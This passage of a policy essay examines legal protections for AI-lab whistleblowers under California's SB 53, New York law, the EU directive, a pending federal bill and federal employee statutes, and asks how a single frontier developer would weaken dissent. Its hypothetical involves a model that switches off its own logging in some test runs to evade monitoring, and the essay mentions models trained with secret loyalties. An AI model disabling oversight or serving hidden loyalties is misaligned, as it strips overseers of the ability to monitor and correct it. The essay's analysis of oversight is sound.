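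SB 53 is strongest once a case reaches court. The employee must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. Her employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. This helps employees because employers rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it had dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. OpenAI would bear much of the burden of proof in that dispute under SB 53, but only if her objections concerned a violation of law or a catastrophic risk, and most objections to a product would not.

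Lawyers disagree about how much a developer must pay if it loses a retaliation case. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's advice to employers, mentions civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. LawAI puts the fine for retaliation at $10,000, which is about ten minutes' revenue for a company that only just qualifies as a large developer. It says the larger figure applies to other breaches of SB 53. LawAI is probably right, because the whistleblower section is in the Labor Code and the transparency rules are in the Business and Professions Code.

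The employee can also sue. Greenberg Traurig says she may recover damages for any harm. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the statute for providing no compensatory or punitive damages and predicts more litigation as a result. The section lists only injunctions and lawyers' fees but lets her use remedies from other laws, so the size of any award is uncertain.

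Even if an employee suffers no retaliation and her report reaches the attorney general, it may not lead to action. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken a law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over the kind of risk she reported. SB 53 thus helps an employee speak and reach an audience, the second and third of the five steps, but does little about the fifth.

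### Other states and Europe

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, is broader. It covers former employees and individual contractors, and it protects someone who reasonably believes that her employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It sets no minimum number of deaths. She may report to a supervisor or a public body, though she must usually try to alert her employer first. If the employer retaliates, she can sue for reinstatement, lost pay and, in bad cases, punitive damages. Employees can learn where to write from a call for complaints that the state's attorney general issued in 2026, but the call can't add to their rights.

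Illinois, in a 2026 act, and Connecticut have also added whistleblower provisions. In Utah, a bill that would have given whistleblowers at large developers a right to sue died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Employment protections generally depend on which state's law covers the worker, so two testers who find the same flaw in the same model can have different rights if one works in San Francisco and the other in Salt Lake City.

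The European Union protects more kinds of people than any of these states. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff, along with colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. The directive has applied expressly to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Whoever reports needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. An employer that punishes someone who has reported must prove it had another reason. National authorities and courts enforce these rights, and the AI Office in Brussels, which supervises general-purpose models, takes reports directly.

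The directive also protects people who go public, but they must normally have told an authority first and waited three months, or six in some cases, without seeing appropriate action. They can skip the wait if the danger to the public is imminent or the authority is unlikely to deal with the problem. The report must concern a breach of European law or conduct that defeats the law's purpose. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a release that is lawful in California may be a breach in Europe. That helps an employee in Paris or Dublin, but probably not one in San Francisco who works under an American contract.

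### The federal bill

The main attempt at a national rule is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Republican Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. The bill was partly a response to OpenAI's exit agreements. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors throughout the AI industry.

The bill would protect reports of two kinds of problem. The first is a security lapse that might let someone steal technology at or beyond the state of the art. The second, which the bill calls an "AI violation", is either a breach of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Many of the dangers that worry safety staff could fit the last part of that definition. For these dangers, the test is whether the employer responded appropriately,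 so an employee whose managers looked at her evidence and went ahead would have to show that going ahead was inappropriate.

An employee would be protected if she reasonably believed what she reported and took it to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member of Congress or a manager, but not to a newspaper. If her employer punished her, she would complain to the Department of Labor, and if it took longer than 180 days to decide, she could sue and have a jury hear the case. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice the pay she had lost, and compensation including legal costs. She could not sign away these rights in a contract, and her employer could not force her into arbitration first.

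Sayidali and colleagues call the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the most robust protection drafted so far for AI employees. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in favour of it to the chairman of the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, which has jurisdiction. Anthropic had lobbied against earlier laws with such protections but included a whistleblower clause in a federal bill it drafted itself, so at least one company the law would bind accepts the principle.

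In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The procedure avoids a long debate but lets any single lawmaker block a bill, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains in its account of another bill that month. The attempt failed, and despite wide support, the bill was still pending on 5 November.

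Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also offered nearly the same text in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But in July the Senate failed to open debate on it, by 50 votes to 46, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* described the bill as still at an impasse in early November. Senate Democrats cited military action involving Iran and the level of funding, neither of which concerned the whistleblower text.

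Any bill that Congress hasn't passed lapses when the session ends in early January 2027 and must be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 seats to 44 in the Senate. Bernie Sanders will probably chair the committee that handles the whistleblower bill, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. He has talked of pausing AI development altogether, so he probably wouldn't think a whistleblower law goes too far.

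A new federal law could also weaken state protections. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar states from imposing duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, though one of its sponsors proposed in November to let more protective state laws stand. Without such a change, the bill could void SB 53's transparency rules. Californians would then lose the right to report breaches of those rules, which is one of SB 53's two grounds for protected reporting, but they might keep the right to report a catastrophic danger.

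### A rule against the contract itself

All the laws so far mainly help an employee after her employer has punished her. By contrast, Rule 21F-17, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2011, prohibits any action to impede a person from contacting the commission about a possible securities violation. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to prevent such contact.

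The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can punish a company for contracts that restrict reporting to the agency, even if no employee has tried to report anything. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million over settlement agreements that had stopped clients from contacting the SEC on their own initiative. The rule applies to public and private companies, and the 2024 complaint against OpenAI relied on it.

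The rule covers only reports to the commission about possible violations of securities law. A tester who found a model behaving dangerously could use it if the company had told investors that its models never behaved that way, but not if the company had disclosed the problem or told investors nothing. The commission enforces the rule, so an employee who wants compensation has to rely on separate provisions against retaliation. The rule would not apply to a government-run project with no investors.

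### When the employer is the government

All these laws would apply to a private monopoly as they do now, but a government-run project would change what they cover. SB 53, the California law, excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it would probably not protect staff of a federal project who report a danger from the project's lawful activity. The federal bill would cover companies that work for the project, but it may not cover a federal agency, because it defines an employer as a "person" engaged in commerce.

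A separate statute, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, protects federal employees who disclose information they reasonably believe shows a violation of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They could therefore report a danger that breaks no law, which many private employees can't safely do today. Congress excluded the main intelligence agencies, whose staff generally have weaker rights.

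The act also protects some disclosures to the press. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that the government planned to take marshals off long flights during a hijacking alert. Members of Congress protested, and the agency dropped the plan within about a day. It dismissed MacLean in 2006 after identifying him as the source. The Supreme Court ruled for him in 2015, holding that the act protects disclosures to the press unless a statute forbids them, and that an agency's own secrecy regulation does not remove that protection. However, if the government classified a tester's results, she would lose this protection and could lawfully show them only to officials cleared to see them.

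If a government instead hired a company to build the models, a second law would apply to the company's staff. It protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients, and Congress made it permanent in December 2016 after a trial period of several years. These employees may report the same kind of danger, as well as gross mismanagement or illegality connected with a federal contract. The law covers reports to members of Congress, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement, courts, and the company managers who deal with misconduct, but not reports to the press. Frontier developers already sell to federal agencies, so some of their employees might be able to use this law today, although a court could ask how the danger relates to the government's contract.

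The contractor law also has a gap when the official who wants a contractor's employee gone works for the government rather than the company. According to the Congressional Record, the Senate took up a bill, S. 874, to protect whistleblowers, including contractors' staff, when a federal employee orders the reprisal. The gap would matter in a single project because such an order could be very hard for a company to refuse if the government were the project's only customer and its manager.

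#### How specific a danger has to be

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" appears in the federal statutes, New York's law and Grassley's bill, and nearly word for word in SB 53. Sayidali and colleagues defend it as a familiar standard that doesn't require anyone to wait for a catastrophe. They are right, but courts developed the standard for dangers that people already understood.

In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the United States Park Police, told the Washington Post that her force had too few officers and that traffic accidents had increased on a parkway that often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The government dismissed her. In 2008 a federal appeals court explained in her case how to decide whether a danger is substantial and specific enough to qualify. The likelihood and timing of the harm bear on whether the danger is specific, and the severity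 of the harm bears on whether it is substantial. A harm that could happen only under speculative or improbable conditions doesn't qualify. The same court later held that Chambers's statement about the parkway disclosed a danger that met the test.

Chambers could point to accidents that had already happened, but someone worried about an AI model usually fears an enormous harm with no date and a probability nobody can calculate. She could easily show that the danger is "substantial" but would struggle to show that it is "specific". Suppose one model has a 50 percent chance of causing 20 deaths within a month, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 10,000 deaths at some point. The expected number of deaths is 10 in both cases. The first danger easily fits the federal standard, but SB 53 excludes it because 20 deaths is below that law's threshold of 50. The second exceeds the SB 53 threshold,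 but a judge could find it too improbable to be specific under either law. It helps that employees need only a reasonable belief, but that belief must still be about a specific danger.

Safety staff in government could also be harder to protect because finding problems is their job. Some federal employees who report wrongdoing as part of their duties have to prove that the agency meant to retaliate, not just that the report contributed to their punishment. A release carried by Capitol Releases describes a Grassley bill that would give them the easier test. The harder test might not apply to someone who tests AI models, since a dangerous model isn't necessarily wrongdoing, but her agency's lawyers would have a strong incentive to argue that she was only doing her job.

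#### Who enforces the law

A civil servant who suffers retaliation usually complains first to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates, and then to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which decides. The president appoints the special counsel and the board's members. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed the special counsel and a member of the board. Leaving seats vacant can do as much harm as dismissing officials. From January 2017 to March 2022 the board had too few members to decide appeals, and thousands of cases piled up.

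For a contractor's employee, the agency's inspector general investigates and the head of the agency decides. Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025. The employee can go to federal court if the agency refuses to help or takes too long, and a civil servant can appeal from the board to a court. Independent judges therefore eventually hear these cases, but the executive controls the early stages, when most of the evidence comes to light. In a single project, the executive would also be the employer. An attorney general investigating a private company has no such stake, unless the government depends on that company for its AI.

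### First the regulator, then the newspaper

Suppose Ruth, whose model switched off its logging in 9 of 200 runs, works in California and believes the planned release is dangerous but lawful. She first sends her table of results to the state attorney general.

She tests models for dangers, so she is very probably a covered employee. But she can't easily claim her employer broke the transparency rules. Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, but LawAI quotes an exception for behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Her managers already call the test contrived, and if they are right, the company had nothing to report.

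The remaining ground for protection is catastrophic danger. The statute lists evading the developer's control, which helps her, but she must also have reasonable cause to believe that the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Nine bad runs on a programming task are weak evidence of that. She has a decent case if she can explain how the same behaviour would let a model carry out a large cyberattack without anyone noticing, but probably not if she can say only that it frightens her.

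Three months later the attorney general has done nothing, perhaps because no law was broken, and the employee gives the table to a newspaper. SB 53 does not protect this second disclosure, so her employer can dismiss her for breaking her confidentiality agreement and may sue her. The leak also weakens any claim that the company really dismissed her for going to the attorney general. The company can now cite the leak as an independent reason, and a judge may well find the evidence for that reason clear and convincing.

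The table shows how she would fare under each law if it applied to her. The New York and European Union rows apply only if she works under their laws, and the last two rows apply only if the government runs the project.

| Law | Sending the result to a regulator | Sending it to a newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Protected if she reasonably fears a specific danger of catastrophe | Not protected |
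| New York's section 740 | Protected if she reasonably fears a specific danger, usually after alerting her employer | Not protected |
| EU directive | Protected if the release may breach the AI Act or defeat its purpose | Protected after a wait without action, or at once if the danger is imminent |
| Federal bill, if passed | Protected if she reasonably believes her employer failed to respond properly to a specific danger | Not protected |
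| Securities rule | Applies only if investors may have been misled, and only to the securities regulator | Does not apply |
| Whistleblower Protection Act (civil servants) | Protected if she reasonably fears a specific danger | Protected on the same ground, unless secrecy law forbids it |
| Contractor law of 2016 | Protected if the recipient is on the statute's list | Not protected |

On paper, a civil servant can tell the press about a danger that breaks no law more safely than a private employee in California can. Ruth might have at least as many written rights in a state project as she has now, but she would at first have to rely on the executive to enforce them, and the executive could remove the most valuable one by making her results secret.

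### What winning is worth without another employer

Suppose Ruth takes her concerns no further than the regulator, her employer dismisses her anyway, and she sues. The main legal remedies are her old job and money, and both help her less when no one else builds frontier AI.

In the earlier model her job was worth 100 to her, a rival's job 80, and the best job outside frontier AI 30. Suppose these are yearly values, and that her 100 is 60 in pay and 40 in the value to her of working on frontier models. The rival's 80 is 50 in pay and 30 in the work, and the outside job's 30 is all pay. Her case takes three years, she has an even chance of winning, and if she wins she gets double her lost pay, as under the federal bill. Courts usually subtract what a worker earned elsewhere in the meantime.

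| Over three years | With a rival | Without a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 60 | 210 |
| Lost pay | 30 | 90 |
| Award if she wins (double lost pay) | 60 | 180 |
| Expected award at even odds | 30 | 90 |
| Expected loss after the award | 30 | 120 |

If her employer has no rival, she can expect three times as much money from the court and still end up with four times the loss. Lost pay is only part of what she gives up, and the rest is larger when she can't do the work anywhere else. Compensatory damages could make up some of the difference, but a court may find it hard to put a monetary value on three years away from research that nobody else does.

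Reinstatement would give a whistleblower her work back, but it would also return her to the people she accused. They could put her on a dull project, leave her out of meetings and keep the newest models from her, and she would have to prove retaliation again. If there were a rival developer, she could win her case, take the money and work there, and her employer would know that when it offered to settle. A sole developer can offer a smaller settlement because it controls the only job she wants.

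Long delays make this worse. The government dismissed Chambers in 2004, and she won her job back in 2011. Policing a park had probably not changed much in those seven years. A tester who spent even three years away from frontier models would return to systems she had never used, long after the model she warned about had been released and replaced.

An order that kept her in her job during the case would therefore help her more than a large award later. In the example, it saves her 20 a year if there is a rival and 70 if there isn't. SB 53 lets a judge grant such an order if she shows reasonable cause, and requires the judge to consider whether her dismissal would deter colleagues from using their rights. The developer can't suspend the order by appealing. This provision would become much more valuable if California ended up with a single developer, though critics of the law have concentrated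 on its narrow definitions.

When a judge thinks that a worker and her managers can no longer work together, the judge can order the employer to pay her until she finds a comparable job. If there is only one employer in the field, there may be no comparable job, and the payments could run for many years. That might deter a company with thin margins, but a developer rich enough to be the only one left could easily afford it, and a government agency would pay with public money.

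Having only one possible employer could also affect people who never complained. LawAI notes that in the Bay Area both members of a couple often work in AI, and that SB 53, unlike the European directive, doesn't protect relatives. At present Ruth and her husband might work for different developers, so her employer has no control over his salary. If only one developer remained, they would probably both work for it, and he could lose his job even if she won her own case.

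## What happens to these signals when no rival employer is left?

If only one frontier developer remained, Ruth could still leave it, unless a government forbade staff to resign. She could teach at a university, test models for an independent evaluator, campaign for regulation at a charity, or write ordinary software for a bank. A foreign developer might hire her. If she had sold enough shares, she could live on her savings for years. But she couldn't make a lateral move, because none of these employers would let her go on testing the most capable models.

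Some of the alternatives would also be worth less than they are today. An evaluator that works for several developers can risk annoying one of them. If only one developer were left, the evaluator would depend on it for every contract and every model, and might hesitate to hire that developer's best-known critic. A university department could be in a similar position if the sole developer, or the government behind it, paid for most of its AI research. Charities, banks and savings don't depend on the developer in this way, but they take Ruth furthest from her work.

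### What goes with the lateral move

Losing the lateral move has four effects, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing about the others.

The most direct effect of having no rival employer is that dissenters who leave can't continue frontier work. This hurts some of them much more than others. A policy researcher who works from published reports can do much the same job at a charity, but someone who specializes in testing models that only the developer has can't. The employees with the best evidence tend to be those who work directly with the models, so they tend to lose the most by leaving.

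The employer, meanwhile, no longer risks losing talent to a competitor. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's ideas into a game that helps separate this effect from Ruth's own loss. In the game, a government takes something from a citizen, for instance by raising her taxes. She can leave, put up with it, or complain, though complaining has a downside for her. If she complains, the government either gives back what it took or ignores her. If it ignores her, she decides again whether to leave.

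Count what the government took as worth 1. Let E be what the citizen gets by leaving, with staying and putting up with the loss worth 0, and let L be what keeping her is worth to the government. The government gives way only if

E > 0 and L > 1

She must prefer leaving to staying after the government ignores her, and the government must value keeping her more than what it took.

Ruth's earlier negotiation fits this game. Her job is worth 100 to her if her managers listen and 75 if they overrule her, so the delay she wants is worth 25. A rival's job is worth 80, which is 5 more than staying after being overruled, so E is 5/25, or 0.2. The delay would cost the company 40 and replacing her would cost it 50, so L is 50/40, or 1.25. Both conditions hold, and the managers agree to the delay. Without a rival, her best offer is worth 30, E falls to −1.8, and the managers can ignore her.

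Suppose 15 of the 50 was the harm from her taking her skills to the rival. With no rival, losing her would do only 35 of harm, which is less than the delay would do, and L falls to about 0.9. The managers would then refuse and let her leave, even if a donor set up a fellowship for dissenters that was worth 80 to Ruth and made it safe for her to go.

Losing Ruth could also cost the company more. A developer with competitors can replace a tester by hiring one of theirs, while a sole developer would have to train somebody or persuade a former employee to come back. If that added more than 5 to the cost, the company would want to keep her after all. Replacing her would probably not be this hard just after a merger, since a project formed from three companies starts with three testing teams.

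When no rival developer is left, outsiders have fewer people who can check a warning. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought point out that a single project would leave fewer actors with the expertise and incentive to expose malpractice. Competitors, they say, have reason to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look more responsible. An academic might have the expertise to examine Ruth's table, but she wouldn't gain customers if the developer turned out to have hidden something.

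Some invented figures illustrate the loss of expertise. Suppose half of the alarming test results that reach a reporter are actually serious. An expert at a rival company, who works with comparable models, judges such results correctly 90 percent of the time, while an academic who has only older models is right 60 percent of the time. The reporter can then be 90 percent sure that Ruth's result is serious if the rival's expert thinks so, but only 60 percent sure if the academic does. Even three academics who independently agree that it is serious raise that only to 77 percent. The rival's expert has a motive to exaggerate, since the story hurts a competitor. But even if she were right only 75 percent of the time when she called a result serious, her opinion would be nearly as informative as those of the three academics together.

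Hadshar and Davidson are particularly worried about secret loyalties, where someone trains a widely used model to serve their own interests while it appears to serve everyone. A tester might notice odd behaviour without being able to prove its cause. She would need independent experts more than usual, but a single project would employ most of them.

Former staff also lose touch with current systems. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, guesses that three to nine months typically pass between a developer having a new capability and telling the public about it. For about that long after resigning, Ruth would know something that outsiders don't. She could then keep up to some extent if she worked at a rival, by using its models to infer what her old employer's could do. If she worked at a university instead, she would fall further behind with each new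 model.

Greater secrecy would give the public more reason to listen to her, but it would also give the developer more reason to call her out of date. If the gap grew to two years, she would know things the public didn't for two years, but the developer would build several models in that time that she had never seen. Some of what she knows would stay relevant for longer. For example, if her managers had misled the board about a test, that would still be worth knowing after they had replaced the model.

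### Five signals, three kinds of employer

The table gives the main change in each signal, all of it inferred.

| Signal | Private monopoly | Government project | Runaway leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal objection | No rival to fear, and none to race | Deadlines may be political | A long lead leaves room to pause |
| Resignation | Rarer, and stronger evidence | Secrecy may hide the reason | Could be for a rival's money |
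| Lateral move | Gone, except abroad | Gone, except to another team | Possible, but to weaker models |
| Public warning | Outsiders check it with older models | Secrecy law may forbid it | Rivals want to check it but may be unable to |
| Collective threat | Quitting is harder, but a stoppage halts the frontier | A strike may be illegal | Leavers could help a rival catch up |

Ruth could still write her memo in all three cases, because she doesn't need another employer to object internally. Managers at a private monopoly would not fear losing her to a competitor, but they would also lose a familiar excuse for ignoring her, that a competitor will release first if they wait. In a government project, a president who had promised results by a certain date could still create pressure to release. Ruth might also have less protection there than she expects if she used an official channel for disagreement.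 *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals against civil servants, calls it "untested" whether the law protects people who use such channels. A runaway leader could most easily agree to a delay, because it could stop for a month and still be first.

If Ruth resigned from a private monopoly, the public could learn more from her departure than from one in today's job market, because comparable jobs would be scarce. Such departures would also be rarer. In a government project, secrecy rules might stop her from explaining why she left, so her protest would look much like a career change. If one company had a runaway lead, a rival that had fallen far behind might pay a great deal for someone who had worked on the leading models, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether Ruth had left out of fear or for a better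 salary.

Some lateral moves would still be possible. Hadshar and Davidson expect that teams inside a single project might still race each other. Those teams would also compete for staff, so Ruth might find another manager who took her result more seriously. That would help if her own manager were the problem, but the same leadership would control both teams. She could also try to found a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did. Under a private monopoly, whatever had driven out the other companies would probably stop her too, and a government that had merged the companies would be unlikely to license a new one.

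Most public warnings come from inside the organisation, whether or not it has rivals. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that in at least 90 percent of its cases the whistleblower was an employee of the organisation at fault. This is partly a matter of definition, since people rarely call an outsider a whistleblower. But it suggests that rivals matter less for raising the first alarm than afterwards, when a reporter needs someone to look at the evidence.

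Under a private monopoly, the reporter could still call academics and regulators. A government project could make it a crime to show them the table. A runaway leader's competitors would be eager to look because they would want the leader slowed down, but they might never have seen a model behave as Ruth's did. As they fell further behind, they would lose the expertise to judge the table while still wanting to see it.

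A collective threat to quit would be much weaker. In the earlier example, a company lost 1,000 by changing course and 50 for each departure, so it gave way if it expected 21 people to leave. If it loses only 35 for each departure, because nobody can join a competitor, it gives way at 29. Fewer people would also be prepared to quit, because no other company could offer them the same work with the same colleagues, as Microsoft could for OpenAI's entire staff in 2023.

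But staff could still stop work without quitting, and having a single employer might strengthen their position. When one developer's staff refuse a task today, competitors carry on, which discourages the staff and alarms their managers. The Google and OpenAI employees who signed *We Will Not Be Divided* feared that the Pentagon would play their companies off against each other. It couldn't do that if they all worked for the same company. If they all stopped work, frontier development would stop too, as long as it still needed them.

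Safety staff in a government project might not be allowed to strike, because American federal employees may not. In 1981 the country's air traffic controllers, whose skills were of little use to anyone but the federal government, went on strike anyway. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them, and they could not return to their old work until 1993. The controllers wanted better pay and shorter hours, and a strike over safety might have more public sympathy. But they had seemed to be in a strong position, because they were trained specialists whom the government could not quickly replace, and it still chose years of disruption over giving in.

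A developer far ahead of its competitors would have most to fear from employees quitting together. Thirty researchers who knew how its best model worked could help a competitor close much of the gap. Trade secret law limits what they could bring with them, but they would still remember which approaches had failed.

### Who hears about it if the project is secret

In Kokotajlo's scenario, secrecy weakens a warning more than the shortage of employers does. He expects whoever first builds AGI to hide it for months while using it to speed up their own research. Only a few teams, the leaders and the security staff would know what the latest systems could do. A few dozen people would assess whether those systems were trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and executive branch officials would read their reports and decide which worries to dismiss.

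He also thinks the project's leaders would brief the White House, even if they cared only about their own power. If the president knew nothing, a whistleblower could alarm him and he might shut the project down. If the leaders had already briefed him and persuaded him that the technology must stay out of Chinese hands, his first thought about the whistleblower would be "Traitor!" The White House could then help discredit her. It would hesitate to ask outside experts whether she was right, since any of them might leak, and the president couldn't judge a technical argument himself.

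If this is correct, Ruth can reach the president and still fail to convince him, because he heard her managers' version first. Other officials might believe her, but Kokotajlo doubts that any other part of the government could shut down the project without the president's approval. That seems a bit too pessimistic about Congress and the courts, which can subpoena witnesses, withhold money or issue orders. But they have to know there is something to investigate, and Kokotajlo notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worked hard to keep Congress from learning about it.

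The scenario doesn't require a single developer, since a company with several competitors could also hide a model and brief the president. That company would have an additional motive, because Kokotajlo lists the fear that competitors will race harder among the reasons for secrecy. A sole developer would have less need to hide a model but would find it easier, since no other company would be close enough to guess from its own experiments what the leader had achieved.

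Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make matters worse by intensifying the race. He changed his mind because he now believes that competitors are already going about as fast as they can, and that the Chinese government will find out anyway. He points out that the Manhattan Project was better hidden from Congress than from Stalin. His argument is plausible about spying but weaker otherwise. A government that knows an American project exists may not know how well it works, and a public announcement could still persuade a hesitant government to spend more. Kokotajlo says he is not confident.

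### Why dissent might do better without rivals

Hirschman would have been wary of assuming that more exits make organisations behave better. One of the cases that led him to write *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* was the Nigerian railway, which stayed inefficient even though trucks competed with it for long-distance freight. The customers who would have complained loudest had switched to trucks. The state covered the railway's losses, so their departure reduced complaints without putting financial pressure on it to improve. Hirschman called such an organisation a lazy monopoly, which benefits from a little competition because its critics leave.

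State schools can work in the same way. If the parents who care most about teaching move their children to private schools, the officials who run the state schools may welcome the drop in complaints. In *Taking Voice Seriously*, the political scientist Schoppa defends this part of Hirschman's argument and recalls his image of pressure escaping through exit, which leaves less steam for voice.

In the same way, OpenAI may have lost some of the people most likely to criticize it, first when employees left to found Anthropic and again in 2024, when Leike and Schulman moved there.

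Clark and colleagues' game, which otherwise favours people who can leave, also produces this result. Suppose Ruth's job is worth 100 to her when her managers listen, and complaining takes 7.5 off that, so a successful complaint leaves her with 92.5. If a rival offers her something worth 95, she will leave without complaining, even though her managers would have agreed to the delay. With an offer worth 80, she would complain forcefully instead.

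Rival employers also do little good if they all behave alike. Schoppa recounts Hirschman's example of a market in which three carmakers all build unsafe cars. Buyers can switch between them without making any of them build a safer one. Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and ended up accusing both. Someone who shares his view would lose little if they could no longer choose between the two.

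Moving would not have taken Ruth out of danger either. Hirschman concluded that nobody can fully leave an organisation whose failures harm the public. A parent who sends her child to a private school, for example, still lives among people educated in state schools. If Ruth's model escapes its developer's control, it can harm her wherever she works. That gives her a reason to stay and fight, but it can also trap her there. Hirschman saw this in officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government to prevent something worse. As the policy became more dangerous, they felt more necessary and were less expected to resign.

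Schoppa goes further, arguing that leaders respond to unhappy members both when the members can leave easily and when they cannot leave. He says formal models such as Clark and colleagues' capture only the first situation, because they cover only the leverage of people who have already organised. But people organise when they share a problem that none of them can escape alone. He takes an example from the political scientist Luis Medina, in which a dictator considers whether he can safely raise water fees fivefold. The increase would hurt nearly everyone at once, so each citizen would have reason to expect others to protest, which would make it safer to join them. Protest also spreads more easily among people who already deal with each other regularly.

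The staff of a single project would deal with each other regularly. If its leaders announced a reckless release, thousands of specialists would learn of it on the same day, and none of them could tell themselves that a better developer was hiring. Hirschman's book had treated complaining as a burden that people try to minimize, but the protests that followed the invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University in 1970 reminded him that people sometimes seek it out and find it deeply fulfilling. Ruth might therefore speak even if she expected nothing to come of it.

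Competition for staff may also intensify the race between developers. Researchers who change jobs take their know-how to the new employer, which helps it catch up and gives the old one a reason to hurry. Hadshar and Davidson accept that merging the Western developers would probably reduce racing among them, but doubt that it would do so by much. This is partly because regulation could slow separate companies too, and partly because competition can make companies safer if customers want safer systems and can tell which ones are safe.

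They find the effect on racing with China unclear. Pooling American computing power might lengthen the American lead and so leave more time for a pause. But China might merge its own developers in response, and a bigger project could be more bureaucratic and less inventive. A government that created the project to beat China might also find it politically hard to stop, however far ahead it was.

The racing argument matters for Ruth because delaying to check her concern costs her employer less when it has no competitor. Suppose a month's delay would cost 40, including 30 from customers who would switch to a competitor in the meantime. With no competitor, the delay would cost 10. Suppose also that her managers are conscientious and would pay up to 15 to find out whether she is right. They would then agree to the delay at a sole developer without any threat from her, whereas in a race they would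 overrule her unless she could threaten to leave.

### An incentive to listen

If her managers would pay nothing to find out, however, the cheaper delay doesn't help Ruth. It still costs 10, and they know she will stay whatever they decide, so they refuse. With a rival's offer, she could have made the same managers accept a delay that cost them 40, because losing her would have cost 50. A sole developer is freer to listen, but its staff can't use a rival's offer to put pressure on indifferent managers, so they depend on having managers who care.

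Schoppa's argument also fits single-actor control less well than it first appears. He expects leaders to respond worst when leaving is possible but difficult, because the people with the best alternatives go and the rest find it harder to organise. A researcher with only one possible frontier employer is in that position, since she can't move to an equal job but can still leave for a university, charity or bank. The most employable critics would gradually do so, and the developer, like the Nigerian railway, would hardly notice the loss. Nobody would be able to leave only if a government stopped its researchers from resigning, and a government willing to do that probably wouldn't tolerate protest.

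Schoppa writes mainly about states, especially those whose leaders need the support of the people they govern. A developer's staff don't elect its directors and have power over it only because it needs their work, so collective voice at a sole developer would still depend on something close to L in Clark and colleagues' game. Solidarity can raise L, since a company that could lose one tester may not be able to manage without two hundred, but it can't do so once the company no longer needs their work.

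Rules inside a single project could make up for some of the missing pressure. Hadshar and Davidson suggest letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, limiting the project's ties to the government, and sharing its risk analyses more widely. But they warn that such rules would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to reverse. They say they have seen no plan that comes close to explaining what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had become enormously powerful. Their tentative best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, though they think that whether a project is run well or badly matters more than the number of projects.

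### When losing rivals matters most

The loss of rival employers would weaken dissent most if managers were indifferent to the danger, staff couldn't do comparable work elsewhere, and the developer decided which outsiders saw its models. A secret government project whose leaders had staked their careers on a deadline could meet all of these conditions from the start. A company that pulled far ahead of its competitors would meet them gradually. In the first months of its lead, employees of competing companies could still judge a leaked result, and the leading company's own staff could still help a competitor catch up. Both would become harder as the lead grew.

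The loss would matter less to someone who, like Coxon, thought the rivals were just as reckless. It would also matter less if independent evaluators could test the newest models without depending on the developer for income, since a reporter could then ask them about Ruth's table. Staff who could lawfully stop work, and whom the developer could not replace, might have more power together than the employees of any one company have now. If managers already took the danger seriously and only the race had kept them from acting, a worried tester could be better off with a single employer.

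Ruth would struggle to tell in advance which kind of managers she had, since both kinds would promise to listen. She might also start with the good kind and get the other kind after a change of chief executive or an election. In a competitive industry, she could then look for another job.

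## What happened to dissenters when one state body employed the whole field?

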